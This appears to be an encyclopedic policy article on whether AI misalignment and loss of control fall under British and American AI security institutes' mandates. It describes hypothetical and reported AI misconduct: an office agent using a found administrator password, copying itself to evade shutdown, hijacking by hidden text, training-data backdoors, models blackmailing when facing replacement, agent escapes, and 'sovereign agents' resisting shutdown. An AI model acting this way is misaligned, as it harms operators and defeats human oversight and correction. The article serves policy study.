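# Misalignment and loss of control in government AI security mandates

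## What misalignment and loss of control mean, and which government bodies are involved

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims or takes actions that its developers or operators did not intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down such a system. For years, academics and a few company research teams studied these problems. Governments took them up in November 2023, when Britain and the United States each founded an institute to study the risks of advanced AI. In 2025 both governments removed "safety" from their institute's name and redefined its task around security, a word that officials mostly use for threats from hostile states, terrorists and criminals.

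### One office agent, four kinds of trouble

Much of the policy argument concerns AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to act with little supervision, for example by running code or sending messages. Suppose a mid-sized company gives an agent its own login to the office network, where it installs software updates overnight, deletes old files and answers requests for technical help. The agent can cause harm in at least four ways, and a government body responsible for one of them may not be responsible for any of the others.

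The most mundane possibility is an ordinary malfunction. Someone tells the agent to delete files more than five years old, but it confuses two date formats and deletes last month's invoices. The agent attempted the right task and made a mistake. A rough test for a malfunction is whether a more capable agent would have avoided it, as one would have here by reading the dates correctly.

Making an agent more capable does not cure misalignment. Suppose staff tell an agent to have every machine up to date by morning, but it lacks the rights to update three of them. The agent finds an administrator's password in a configuration file, logs in with it and finishes the job. No outsider tampered with the agent and nothing in it broke. The staff wanted the updates, but they did not want their own software using other people's passwords, and a more capable agent would just have found more passwords.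 Misalignment can be hard to distinguish from malfunction, since a badly misread instruction could count as either. The term also covers a very wide range of behaviour, from a shortcut like this one to a system concealing a long-term aim of its own.

Now the administrator notices the odd login and disables the agent's account. If the agent stops, the company has had a misaligned agent but kept control of it. But suppose that during the night the agent had opened a second account and started a copy of itself on another server, because an interruption would have left the updates unfinished. The company has then lost control, because disabling the first account does not stop the copy and the staff cannot say which machines it has changed. The policy responds to a fear of the same thing at a much larger scale. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British institute's founding paper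 from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, recorded the concern of some experts that humanity could lose control of advanced systems, perhaps permanently.

Misuse is harm done by a person who uses an AI system for a hostile or criminal end. For example, a departing employee might tell a company's AI agent to copy the payroll database to a private account. The agent obeys, and may be working exactly as its makers designed it. A variant called agent hijacking, or indirect prompt injection, is harder to classify. An outsider sends a help request containing a hidden line of text that tells the agent to send out the payroll file, and the agent follows it as if it came from the company. The operator did not intend this, so it counts as misalignment under a loose definition, but a security team would treat it as an attack and look for the outsider.

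In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA made this distinction in joint guidance. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) introduced the term "control incident" for significant uninstructed actions by an agent that breach the limits or oversight its operator set. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. An agent that acts on an injected prompt therefore counts as instructed, as does one with a deliberately built-in backdoor. Under this definition, the agent that borrowed a password could cause a control incident, but the hijacked agent's actions result from an attack.

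These cases can look alike in the company's logs. If the payroll file is sent out at three in the morning under the agent's login, the log entry is the same whether a thief gave the order, a hidden line of text gave it, the agent mixed up two folders, or the agent was pursuing a goal that nobody set. To tell these cases apart, an investigator has to find out why the agent acted. This is a large part of the purpose of alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems reliably do what is intended and how to tell whether they do. One branch, interpretability, explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings.

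### Mandates and short lists

A mandate is the set of tasks and limits that a government sets for a body in law, orders, ministerial statements or published remits. The AI institutes have operated mostly under mandates not set in statute, which a minister can change without the legislature's approval. The British institute started from a policy paper that the Secretary of State presented to Parliament. The American one still had no statute of its own in June 2026, when a House committee advanced a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte that would put it into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

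The wording of their remits matters more for these bodies than for a large ministry because they are small. The US institute gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The British body, now the AI Security Institute, puts its funding at £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100. Neither budget is enough to test every model thoroughly for every danger, so each institute has to choose what to test for, and the obvious choices are the risks listed in its remit.

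Each kind of test needs different specialists, who cannot easily do one another's jobs. To find out whether a model helps people make biological weapons, an institute needs biologists and usually access to knowledge that governments keep secret. Cyber tests need simulated company networks and people who know how to break into them. A test for loss of control needs a staged setting, like the office described above, in which an agent has the opportunity to exceed its instructions. It also needs researchers who can work out whether the agent behaved well because it is reliable or because it detected the test. A director with ten posts to fill and a remit that names cyber attacks, biology and chemistry will probably hire for those subjects rather than for loss of control.

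Hiring also affects what an institute can publish, since it can only report on what it has tested. NIST's current page for the US institute, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives those three risks as its examples of "demonstrable risks". It introduces them with "such as", so the list does not forbid work on other risks. But officials have to justify spending scarce money on a risk outside the list, while they can leave that risk alone without giving a reason.

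The Associated Press story slightly overstated the case when it described an American institute as having stopped publishing its research altogether. Congress had started asking in August 2026 why the institute's reports on AI systems had stopped appearing, but on 24 November the institute asked for public comment on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the field's word for the extra ability that people gain from using a model.

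### The two institutes

The UK institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team set up earlier in 2023 with an initial £100 million. Its original mission was "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI by testing advanced systems, doing basic safety research and exchanging information. The Department named four areas for the first tests: capabilities that help malicious people, effects on society, the strength of a system's safeguards, and loss of control.

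The founding paper listed three abilities under loss of control: deceiving human operators, replicating autonomously and adapting to human attempts to intervene. The runaway office agent would need all three. The paper also raised the possibility of tracking how far AI systems could help build more powerful ones. The institute was never a regulator. It would not declare any system "safe" and had no say over whether a company released a model. It still names alignment and control among its research areas.

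The US institute opened inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. Its original job was to assess the risks of AI systems and develop tests and voluntary guidelines. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) called it a standards-setting body and AI testbed. The institute depended on AI companies' cooperation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the leading developers agreed under President Biden to share details of their models with the institute, and NIST signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. President Trump rescinded Biden's main order on AI, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, on 20 January 2025, his first day back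 in office.

The administration hired a director for the American body in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, which left the head of NIST as acting director. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three of the institute's senior officials would move to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.

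### The security agencies

Four older and much larger organisations are also involved. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the US Defense Department, collects foreign communications and helps to protect the government's most sensitive networks. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave it the lead on a classified benchmark for deciding which AI systems are "covered frontier models". These are models that the government designates for early access because of their cyber capabilities. The order asks companies to let officials examine them for up to 30 days before wider release, but participation is voluntary. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary of the order, NIST is one of several agencies contributing to a Treasury-led disclosure framework.

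The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian government networks and helps operators of infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals defend theirs. It can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, which neither AI institute can do. Britain's nearest equivalent is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, which advises government, companies and the public. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the NCSC advised running AI agents in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments, with human oversight and tight limits on access.

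The US Department of Energy maintains the country's nuclear weapons and runs national laboratories with some of the world's largest supercomputers, so it has the machines and the scientists with security clearances for tests that a small civilian institute could not do alone. NIST lists it among the departments that the US institute coordinates its evaluations with. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president also told the department, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI.

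### The renamings

The names changed as follows.

- **February 2025.** The UK AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The abbreviation, AISI, stayed the same.
- **3 June 2025.** Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as MeriTalk reported and Carvao (2025) noted in an opinion piece the next day. Less than a week earlier Axios had heard of a different plan, for a "Center for AI Safety and Leadership".
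- **29 September 2026.** Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), it replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence". "Super Intelligence", or SI, is now the administration's name for all AI, including quite modest systems, although researchers normally keep the word for systems far beyond human ability.
- **By 12 October 2026.** CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name Reuters used that day.
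- **By the end of October 2026.** The NSA's AI Security Center had become the Super Intelligence Security Center, the name it used as co-author of the guidance on control incidents.

### Two questions

Whether a misaligned AI is a security problem depends on how security is defined. In its 2023 paper, the British government defined AI safety as the understanding, prevention and mitigation of harms from AI, deliberate or accidental, and AI security as the protection of AI systems from attacks by malicious actors. The office agent with the borrowed password is a safety problem but not a security problem under these definitions, because no malicious actor is involved, unless the agent itself counts as one. The Congressional Research Service drew a similar contrast in July 2026, giving alignment with human values as its example of safety and defence against cyberattacks as its example of security.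 Governments do not always keep to their own definitions, though, and they have previously extended "national security" to pandemics and energy supplies, which often involve no attacker.

The second question is what work continued under the new names. An institute's title and written remit don't reliably show whether it still employs alignment researchers or tests for loss of control. Only the record of tests, guidance, publications and grants since early 2025 can show what happened in each country.

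## Whether a misaligned AI can count as a security threat

Security analysts and safety engineers both try to prevent losses, but analysts look for an opponent while engineers look for something that might break. A misaligned AI fits neither approach neatly, because no enemy sent it, yet it may find ways around whatever blocks it.

### Threats and hazards

In the usual security model, a threat is an actor that wants to do harm (intent), has the means to do it (capability) and can reach the target (opportunity). Analysts sometimes write the threat as the product of the three, mainly to show that it disappears if any one is zero. For example, a locksmith could open most of the doors in town but has no intent to break in, and a burglar in prison has the intent and the capability but no opportunity.

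Safety engineers work with hazards, which are conditions that can lead to harm without anyone intending it, such as a corroded valve or a warning light that operators misread. They estimate how often each component fails, add barriers, and calculate how often all the barriers would fail together. They assume that no opponent is trying to evade inspection or defeat the barriers.

The US Department of Homeland Security's *DHS Risk Lexicon* (2010) defines a threat as any natural or man-made occurrence, individual, entity or action with the potential to cause harm. The drilling industry's IADC Lexicon reproduces this definition. *Appendix E Glossary*, a list of terms from the department's 2008 edition, has narrower entries. It defines an adversary as an individual, group, organisation or government that conducts harmful activities or intends to, and an accidental hazard as one that comes from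 "negligence, error, or unintended failure".

Under the broad definition, a misaligned AI can be a threat whether or not it has intentions. The department's note on estimating threats is harder to apply. For deliberate threats, analysts estimate how likely an adversary is to attempt an attack, given its intent and capability. For all other threats, they estimate how likely the hazard is to occur. An analyst assessing an AI agent has to pick one of these methods. The first involves studying what the agent is trying to do, and the second counting how often it goes wrong.

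Official bodies also define "threat" differently. A glossary from the German research organisation Fraunhofer lists one definition that requires an entity with "motivation, intention and capability to commit a malicious act", and a NATO definition that covers any event able to disrupt critical infrastructure. An agency using the first definition would need evidence of a motive before it could treat an AI agent as a threat, while an agency using NATO's would only need evidence that the agent could cause such disruption.

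### Actor, intent, capability and opportunity

The office agent that borrowed an administrator's password to finish its updates is a fair test of the security model.

It is not obvious whether the actor is the model or a single agent built on it. The same model may be running in thousands of companies, mostly without incident. In March 2026, three researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington defence think tank, sent the US institute advice on agent security. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026) argued that the risk is not inherent in the model, since one agent can be far more dangerous than another built on the same model, depending on how people deploy them. An analyst who names the model as the actor therefore includes many harmless copies, but the single agent may have existed for only one night.

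Intent is the hardest element to apply to an AI system. Nobody has a reliable way to establish whether an AI system wants anything in the human sense. In a weaker sense, a system wants an outcome if it steers towards it and changes its methods when something gets in the way. A chess program "wants" to win in this sense, and a human player who plans on that assumption will do better than one who expects random moves. The office agent also meets this definition, because it found another route when it lacked the rights it needed to install updates. But it had no aim of harming the company. The damage was a side effect, as it may be in many cases of misalignment, and the classic threat model does not account well for an actor that does harm without seeking it.

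Alignment researchers measure a model's propensity, meaning how often it takes an unwanted action when given the chance in a staged situation. Propensity is a frequency, like an engineer's failure rate, but each event counted looks like a decision. It is also less dependable than a failure rate, because a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

Capability is the easiest element to establish, since testers can put an agent in a simulated network and see how far it gets. An AI agent differs most from a spy or a thief in its opportunity, because the company gives it a login, while a burglar has to find a way in. The company can also take that opportunity away as long as the agent runs on its machines. Hayum and colleagues included permissions and isolation among ten factors that determine how risky an agent is, and noted that an agent that can only read data poses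 a different risk from one that can modify systems.

So the office agent has capability and opportunity, but intent only in the weak sense. That may be enough for someone planning security defences, though it would not be enough for a prosecutor.

### One theft with four possible causes

Suppose the office agent copies a file of administrator credentials to a server outside the company. This could have happened in at least four ways.

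- **An order.** An employee who is about to leave told the agent to send the file.
- **A hijacking.** The agent processed a supplier's invoice containing hidden text, and the text told it to send the file.
- **Sabotage.** Months earlier, someone had slipped examples into the model's training data that taught it to send out credentials whenever it met a certain phrase. Specialists call this data poisoning, and the hidden behaviour it leaves is a backdoor.
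- **No instruction.** The agent's job was to keep the backups running. A password reset had once locked it out, so it stored a copy of the credentials where no reset would reach them.

The staff do the same work on the first morning in every case, before they know the cause. The credentials are outside the network, and the staff cannot know who has read them. They have to change the passwords, suspend the agent, find out which machines those passwords opened and look for accounts that nobody recognises. They also need to keep the logs, the agent's instructions, every document it read, any written reasoning it produced and the exact version of the model.

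Finding the cause is slower. An investigator can read the operator's instructions, search the incoming documents for hidden text, and run the agent again without the suspicious invoice. A backdoor is harder to find, because the model behaves normally until it meets the trigger. According to Hayum and colleagues, such investigations are difficult because an agent's behaviour comes from billions of learned parameters, so there is no faulty line of code to find, and because the agent may act differently each time it runs. In practice, an investigator may conclude that nobody instructed the agent only after failing to find anyone who did, so a well-hidden attack could pass for misalignment.

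The cause matters for what happens next.

| Cause | Who is to blame | Whom the law can deter or punish | What needs fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | The employee | The employee | Staff access; the model may need no change |
| Hijacking | The outsider, and perhaps whoever let the agent read untrusted files | The outsider, if anyone can find them | Input checks, and training to resist hidden instructions |
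| Sabotage | The saboteur, and perhaps a developer who vetted the data badly | The saboteur, who may work for a foreign state | The model, for every customer who uses it |
| No instruction | The developer or the company, if either was careless | Nobody for the theft itself; a court might hold a firm liable | The model's training, and the permissions it had |

If staff mistake a hijacked agent for a misaligned one, they may retrain the model while the attacker tries another company. If they make the opposite mistake, they look for an outsider who does not exist and then put the misaligned agent back to work.

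Between governments the stakes could be much higher. Strategists use the term "catalytic nuclear war" for a war between two nuclear powers that a third party deliberately sets off. In their scenarios, the third party is normally a smaller state or a terrorist group. Panda (2026), in *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, speculated that it could also be an AI outside anyone's control. A government that found an intruder in its military networks would have to work out whether a rival had sent it, under much greater time pressure than the office staff.

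The American guidance on control incidents separates uninstructed actions from the other three causes. That is a sensible way to sort solved cases, but it is less useful for deciding who should respond, because an agency with authority only over attacks would have to finish most of the investigation before it knew whether it had authority over the case. This is a practical argument for giving security bodies responsibility for misalignment, and it doesn't depend on any view about machine intent.

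### The AI agent as an insider

Security departments already deal with people who do harm through a legitimate login. The US government's 2012 National Insider Threat Policy covers insiders who use their access to do harm "wittingly or unwittingly", so malice is not required even when the insider is a person. The policy applies to a clerk who falls for a fraudulent email as well as one who sells secrets.

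The comparison with insiders works well for AI agents in several respects. An agent already has access to an organisation's systems and information about where things are. Hayum and colleagues observed that an organisation using agents has to trust their judgement as well as their execution, as an employer does with staff. The usual precautions against insiders also apply: giving each worker only the access the job needs, requiring a second person to approve large payments, and keeping records that the worker cannot edit.

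Some experimental evidence suggests that a misaligned AI can count as a security threat. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic researchers placed 16 leading models in simulated companies, with ordinary business goals and access to email. When the company planned to replace a model, or changed direction in a way that conflicted with the model's goal, some models resorted to blackmail or leaked confidential documents without being told to. The researchers had built the scenarios so that the models had few other ways to achieve their goals, so the results show that such behaviour is possible but are weak evidence of how often it would happen in a real office. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, October 2026) still classed "insider infiltration" by AI as hypothetical, along with full escape, but reported that AI systems had already broken into other people's systems and broken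 out of their own confinement.

Other parts of an insider programme do not transfer to AI agents. Investigators look for debts, grievances and foreign contacts, and an AI agent has none of these. The threat of prison has no obvious effect on it. A thousand agents running one model may also all respond alike to the same situation, whereas one bank clerk's theft gives the bank no reason to expect every other clerk to steal on the same day. However, an employer can try to put an AI agent through ten thousand staged temptations and read a record of its reasoning, which it cannot do with a job applicant. This is roughly what alignment evaluations are for.

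### Defences that work whatever the cause

For decades, some safety engineers have argued that their profession and security should share practices. In *Systems thinking for safety and security*, Young and Leveson observed that both professions exist to prevent losses. They proposed that security teams spend less time on who might attack and more on the conditions under which a system could cause a loss. For example, a plant operator who believes that an open valve is closed may leave it open at the wrong moment. Whether the sensor failed or an intruder falsified the reading, the plant needs a second, independent check on the valve.

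Some safeguards for AI agents also work against both misalignment and attackers. Hayum and colleagues recommended monitoring an agent's visible reasoning and having people review its work at intervals, and said that these measures can catch both misalignment and compromise by an attacker. Limits on access also work whatever the cause, because an agent that cannot open the credentials file cannot send it out, whether it is following orders, has been hijacked or is acting on its own. In *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, Mahmood (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, described agents' unpredictable behaviour and their vulnerability to hijacking and poisoning together as "legitimate security concerns". The argument for treating misalignment as a security threat therefore doesn't depend on a particular view of AI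 risk or on sympathy for the AI safety field.

Emergency planners also prepare for harms whether or not anyone intended them. A hospital needs backup power after a storm or a bombing. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, treats loss of control as a class of emergency for which governments should have response protocols ready. It refers to "unintended failures" where a threat analyst would refer to adversaries.

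Detection is the weak point because conventional security tools look for signs of an intruder, such as a login from a strange country, while a misaligned agent uses its own login from its usual machine. After several agents escaped from tests in the summer of 2026, Verma (2026) argued in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that AI companies had moved quickly to lock down their systems, but their ability to detect loss of control lagged behind. A security agency that took on misalignment without hiring alignment researchers would have the right containment procedures but might not know when to use them.

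### Agents that search for weaknesses

The case for counting a misaligned AI as a security threat is strongest where the hazard model stops working. Suppose a company puts two barriers between its agent and the credentials file, and each stops 99 attempts in 100. If the barriers fail independently, only one attempt in 10,000 gets past both. An engineer might accept that rate for a component that rarely fails.

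But an agent with a task to finish can keep trying. If it makes 500 attempts overnight, its chance of getting through at least once is 1 − (0.9999)^500, or about 5 per cent. That figure holds only if it tries at random. A capable agent may notice that both barriers depend on the same configuration file, change the file and pass both at once. The engineer's multiplication is then invalid, because the failures are no longer independent.

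The Homeland Security definitions use the term "threat shifting" for adversaries changing their plans in response to countermeasures. An AI agent that looks for a password after a system refuses it access is doing this, whether or not it wants anything, unlike a flood or a corroded valve. Designers of barriers should therefore plan as if for an intelligent opponent, which security teams have far more practice doing than safety engineers.

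The argument applies only to some misaligned systems. A chatbot that flatters its users against its developer's wishes is misaligned, but it does not probe networks. The threat model becomes more useful the more persistently an agent pursues its task and the better it is at finding ways around obstacles.

### CNAS on agents that nobody can switch off

At the end of October 2026, CNAS published its own case for inclusion, by the same three researchers. *Sovereign Agents: The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control* builds on their March advice, which warned of "cyberautonomy", an agent's ability to persist and operate with no human principal. In March they thought the minimum abilities for this were not far off: establishing itself on outside machines, earning money to pay for them, improving itself, evading shutdown and copying itself to new hardware. They also pointed out that people were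 deliberately building platforms to make cyberautonomy possible.

The October report distinguishes two kinds of agent outside human control. A persistent agent still pursues a fixed goal that could in principle be completed, while a sovereign agent pursues its own survival indefinitely. Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) summarised the worry as agents that never stop, rather than agents that go rogue on a task. According to *Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026), a jokey blog post in the voice of an AI agent, the report lists seven capabilities, two of which are enough for minimal sovereignty: keeping its own model and computing power running, and revising its own goals. The other five are acquiring resources, spreading as a population, coordinating with other agents, resisting shutdown and improving itself.

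A sovereign agent would fit the threat model much better than the office agent does. If it pays for its own servers, no operator can take away its opportunity to act. If it revises its own goals, its aims no longer come from a task somebody set. It would also be a distinct actor, unlike one copy of a company's software. Defence analysts could treat it much as they treat a non-state armed group.

No sovereign agent is publicly known to exist, though the CNAS researchers wrote that such agents are either possible already or soon will be. The agents that escaped during tests in 2026 fell short of the definition. *On the Loose*, a Hyperdimensional newsletter article about the most serious of those escapes, called OpenAI's agents rogue but not sovereign. It noted that they had reached the internet while the model itself stayed on OpenAI's computers, where someone could have shut it down. The agents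 had not copied themselves or looked for other machines to run on.

The CNAS argument therefore gives defence agencies a good reason to prepare for one extreme form of loss of control, but less reason to care about the agent with the borrowed password. A mandate written around sovereign agents would not cover most misalignment. The recommendations in Hermes's summary are broader than the scenario, though, and include compulsory incident reports, isolated test facilities and a public-private group modelled on the one that fought the Conficker computer worm in 2009.

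### Whether talk of intent misleads

Many critics dislike the language of threats because it suggests a mind with hostile plans. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) called "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines and obscures other important issues. One of those issues is responsibility, since officials who say that an agent attacked a company draw attention away from the people who trained it, gave it tools and left it running. A firm facing a lawsuit might welcome the idea that its software acted alone.

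This is a good objection to the vocabulary but a weaker one to the policy. Techdirt did not use it to dismiss the danger, and the same article counted three major incidents of agents escaping confinement and reported growing concern among researchers. An agency can prepare for software that searches for weaknesses without taking a view on what the software wants, just as engineers can say water "finds" a crack without implying that it has a motive. The risk of excusing the developer is real, but policymakers can manage it by keeping rules about developers' duties separate from the rules for emergency response.

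### Nobody to deter

Deterrence works by convincing an opponent that an attack would do it more harm than good, which assumes the opponent has something to lose and knows it. Even people who describe advanced AI as a matter of national security tend to aim deterrence at governments. The Center for AI Safety has promoted a doctrine called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which rivals would preventively sabotage a state that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance. The doctrine is meant to deter states and includes no way to deter the AI itself.

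The same difficulty arises in criminal law. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, August 2026) says it would be a felony for a human to do what OpenAI's models did when they used exposed logins to try to break into another company. But the main American hacking statute punishes people who knowingly or intentionally access a computer without permission, and here the agent is not a person and the company may not have known about the access.

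One reply is that security agencies spend much of their time on things they cannot deter. A computer worm keeps spreading after its author has lost interest, and defenders respond by closing the security holes it uses. Strategists call this deterrence by denial when there is an opponent to discourage, but it is worth doing even when there is none. The other reply is that governments can put pressure on people instead. CNAS wants Congress to make those who release sovereign agents liable for the resulting harm. Civil liability can be based on carelessness, so a court would not need to find that anyone, let alone a machine, had a guilty mind. The objection still partly holds, because retaliation, sanctions and arrest are a large part of what security agencies can do, and they are mostly useless against an uninstructed agent.

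### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the whole approach. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, as a very important tool that people can keep under control by fairly ordinary means. They expect its effects to spread over decades because organisations change slowly. They regard catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk and doubt that it should drive policy. In their view, a system that dangerously misreads its instructions would fail at many small tasks first, and sensible organisations would not then trust it with large ones. They prefer measures familiar from other industries, such as audits, fail-safes and limits on access, and warn against concentrating control over AI in a few hands.

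If they are right, treating misalignment as a security threat has a drawback, because security agencies work in secret and favour restrictions. Much of what is known about unreliable AI comes from researchers who publish their tests and let others repeat them, and classification would make both harder.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker where it expects people to hold back unreliable systems. Hayum and colleagues described the case of OpenClaw, a platform from early 2026 that lets an agent restart itself continually and act on a user's behalf. Its agents were often insecure and unreliable, yet it became one of the fastest-growing open-source projects ever. People did not wait for it to prove reliable on small tasks. The argument is stronger on remedies, because Narayanan and Kapoor recommend limits on access and human checkpoints, as security specialists do. The two sides could agree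 on nearly everything the office should do with its agent, but they would still disagree about whether an intelligence agency should be involved.

### Losing control without a break-out

A security agency might also look for the wrong thing. Agencies that deal with attacks are good at noticing events such as breaches, escapes and thefts, but people could lose control of AI without any of these. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI takes over these roles one at a time, institutions will have less and less reason to respond to what people want, even if every AI system does exactly as its operator asks. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Agents* (2025) listed gradual disempowerment and catastrophic misuse among the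 most pressing risks from agents.

Some security specialists accept that loss of control could happen gradually. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) borrowed a method from intelligence work called indications and warning, in which analysts decide in advance which signs would precede an attack and then watch for them. They ranked loss of control by severity, up to a fifth level at which corrective measures no longer work and few ways remain to contain the harm. Their employer, the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, expects loss of control to emerge gradually, as models gain influence over social, economic and other decisions. Analysts could plausibly use a method for spotting slow preparations for war to spot that too. *The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, a company that tests AI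 systems for deception, also described degrees of loss of control and presented it to policymakers as a threat to national security and to society.

The reply covers only part of the objection. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) defines loss of control as models diverging from authorised constraints until their operators can no longer prevent or limit the results. In the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, no model has to diverge from an authorised constraint. A ministry lets an AI system draft its decisions, then lets it make the minor ones, and after some years no longer employs anyone who could make them without it. Officials sign off on each step, so an analyst watching for unauthorised behaviour would have nothing to report, and it is hard to see which security agency would have the authority to tell the ministry to stop.

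## Loss of control in the UK AI Security Institute's mandate

The institute already worked on loss of control when British ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and gave it a new statement of purpose. That statement left out loss of control, but the institute's published plans included it again before the end of the year.

### From the new name to the current list

When it announced the new name, the government said the change reflected a focus on serious AI risks with security implications. Its examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, all of which involve a person using AI to do harm. Loss of control was not among them, although ministers had made it one of the four subjects of the first tests in 2023. The government did not tell the institute to stop working on loss of control, but it did say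 explicitly that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, from later in 2025, lists the same kinds of misuse in its summary of serious risks and adds "risks from autonomous systems". The institute meant this to cover both misuse that escalates out of control and systems "taking harmful action without meaningful human oversight", which does not require anyone to intend harm. The team in charge had a more explicit brief to find out whether models can subvert the measures meant to control them, and how prone they are to severely misaligned actions, such as trying to escape human control permanently.

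The agenda is less clear about why this work belongs in a security body. The institute gave its criteria twice. One passage favours risks that could cause severe and widespread harm *or* threaten national security, while the other favours risks that could do both. Loss of control meets the first version on severity alone, but it meets the second only if it counts as a threat to national security even when no hostile state or criminal is behind it. The institute included loss of control, and the difference between the passages may just be loose drafting.

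The team took its methods from safety engineering rather than threat analysis. It used fault tree analysis, which starts from an accident and works back through the combinations of failures that could produce it. For the runaway office agent, the accident would be that staff cannot shut the agent down, and one branch of the tree would require both a second account and a failure to check new accounts. The team also used system-theoretic process analysis, which Leveson developed to find unsafe interactions in complex systems. It then built tests for the abilities that would defeat the existing controls.

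The AI Security Institute's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, a statement on technical solutions, describes the dangers of adversaries misusing AI to cause large-scale harm and of developers losing control of highly intelligent systems. The institute assigned misuse to its Safeguards Analysis team and loss of control to separate Control and Alignment teams.

The institute's reason for the split is that misuse safeguards are not designed to resist a misaligned AI that deliberately subverts them. For example, a filter that refuses to write malware judges users' requests, so it does nothing about the office agent with the borrowed password, which nobody asked to act that way. The Safeguards team handles poisoned training data and hidden instructions because an outsider is responsible for them. American agencies later made much the same distinction in their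 guidance on control incidents.

Control research also differs from alignment research. Control researchers try to stop a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned, for instance by having a second model monitor it and a person check whatever looks suspicious. The institute believes that such methods become unreliable above some level of capability because human checkers can no longer keep up, so it also wants alignment research for more capable systems.

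By June 2026, the AI Security Institute was listing seven examples of its research areas. Two were about misuse (cyber misuse and safeguards), three were about loss of control (alignment, control and autonomy), and the other two were human influence and societal resilience. Autonomy covers whether models can do their own AI research, copy themselves, manipulate people and otherwise evade control. The count is a crude measure because it does not show how many people work on each area, but the inclusion of alignment suggests that the institute had not abandoned it.

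Ministers have since adopted similar language. The 2023 National Risk Register, the government's public list of dangers to the country, gave misinformation and reduced economic competitiveness as its examples of what AI might do. Three years later, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, went much further in a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), warning of a significant risk to public safety and national security if AI capabilities outrun the techniques for controlling and reliably directing them. He also said the institute's founding purpose included working with developers to strengthen "security and alignment" before release.

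None of this wording is in statute. The institute called its agenda a snapshot and said the list of risks might change with advice from government, society and the national security agencies.

### A directorate that moved to the centre

For most of its history, the AI Security Institute was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, meaning a division of the ministry with no separate legal existence. In July 2026, ministers moved it to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government. The government announced the move in *Machinery of Government changes* (Cabinet Office, 2026), along with its decision to distribute the science department's functions among other ministries. In October, the institute's website still described it as part of the old department.

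The move brought the institute closer to the Prime Minister and placed it beside a new AI Taskforce, whose job is to drive the government's AI strategy and use AI to support growth and improve public services. Jade Leung, previously the institute's chief technology officer, now works for both, as the institute's vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). This could help a warning about loss of control reach the people who set policy, but it could also be awkward, because the same small group at the centre of government wants the public sector to adopt AI quickly.

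The institute's links with defence and intelligence predate the move. Its partners include the National Cyber Security Centre, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the Laboratory for AI Security Research. Adam Beaumont, its interim director in the first half of 2026, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ. These links make it easier to learn what real attackers do, but also limit what the institute can publish. It said in its agenda that it could not disclose all its methods and aims because the work was sensitive.

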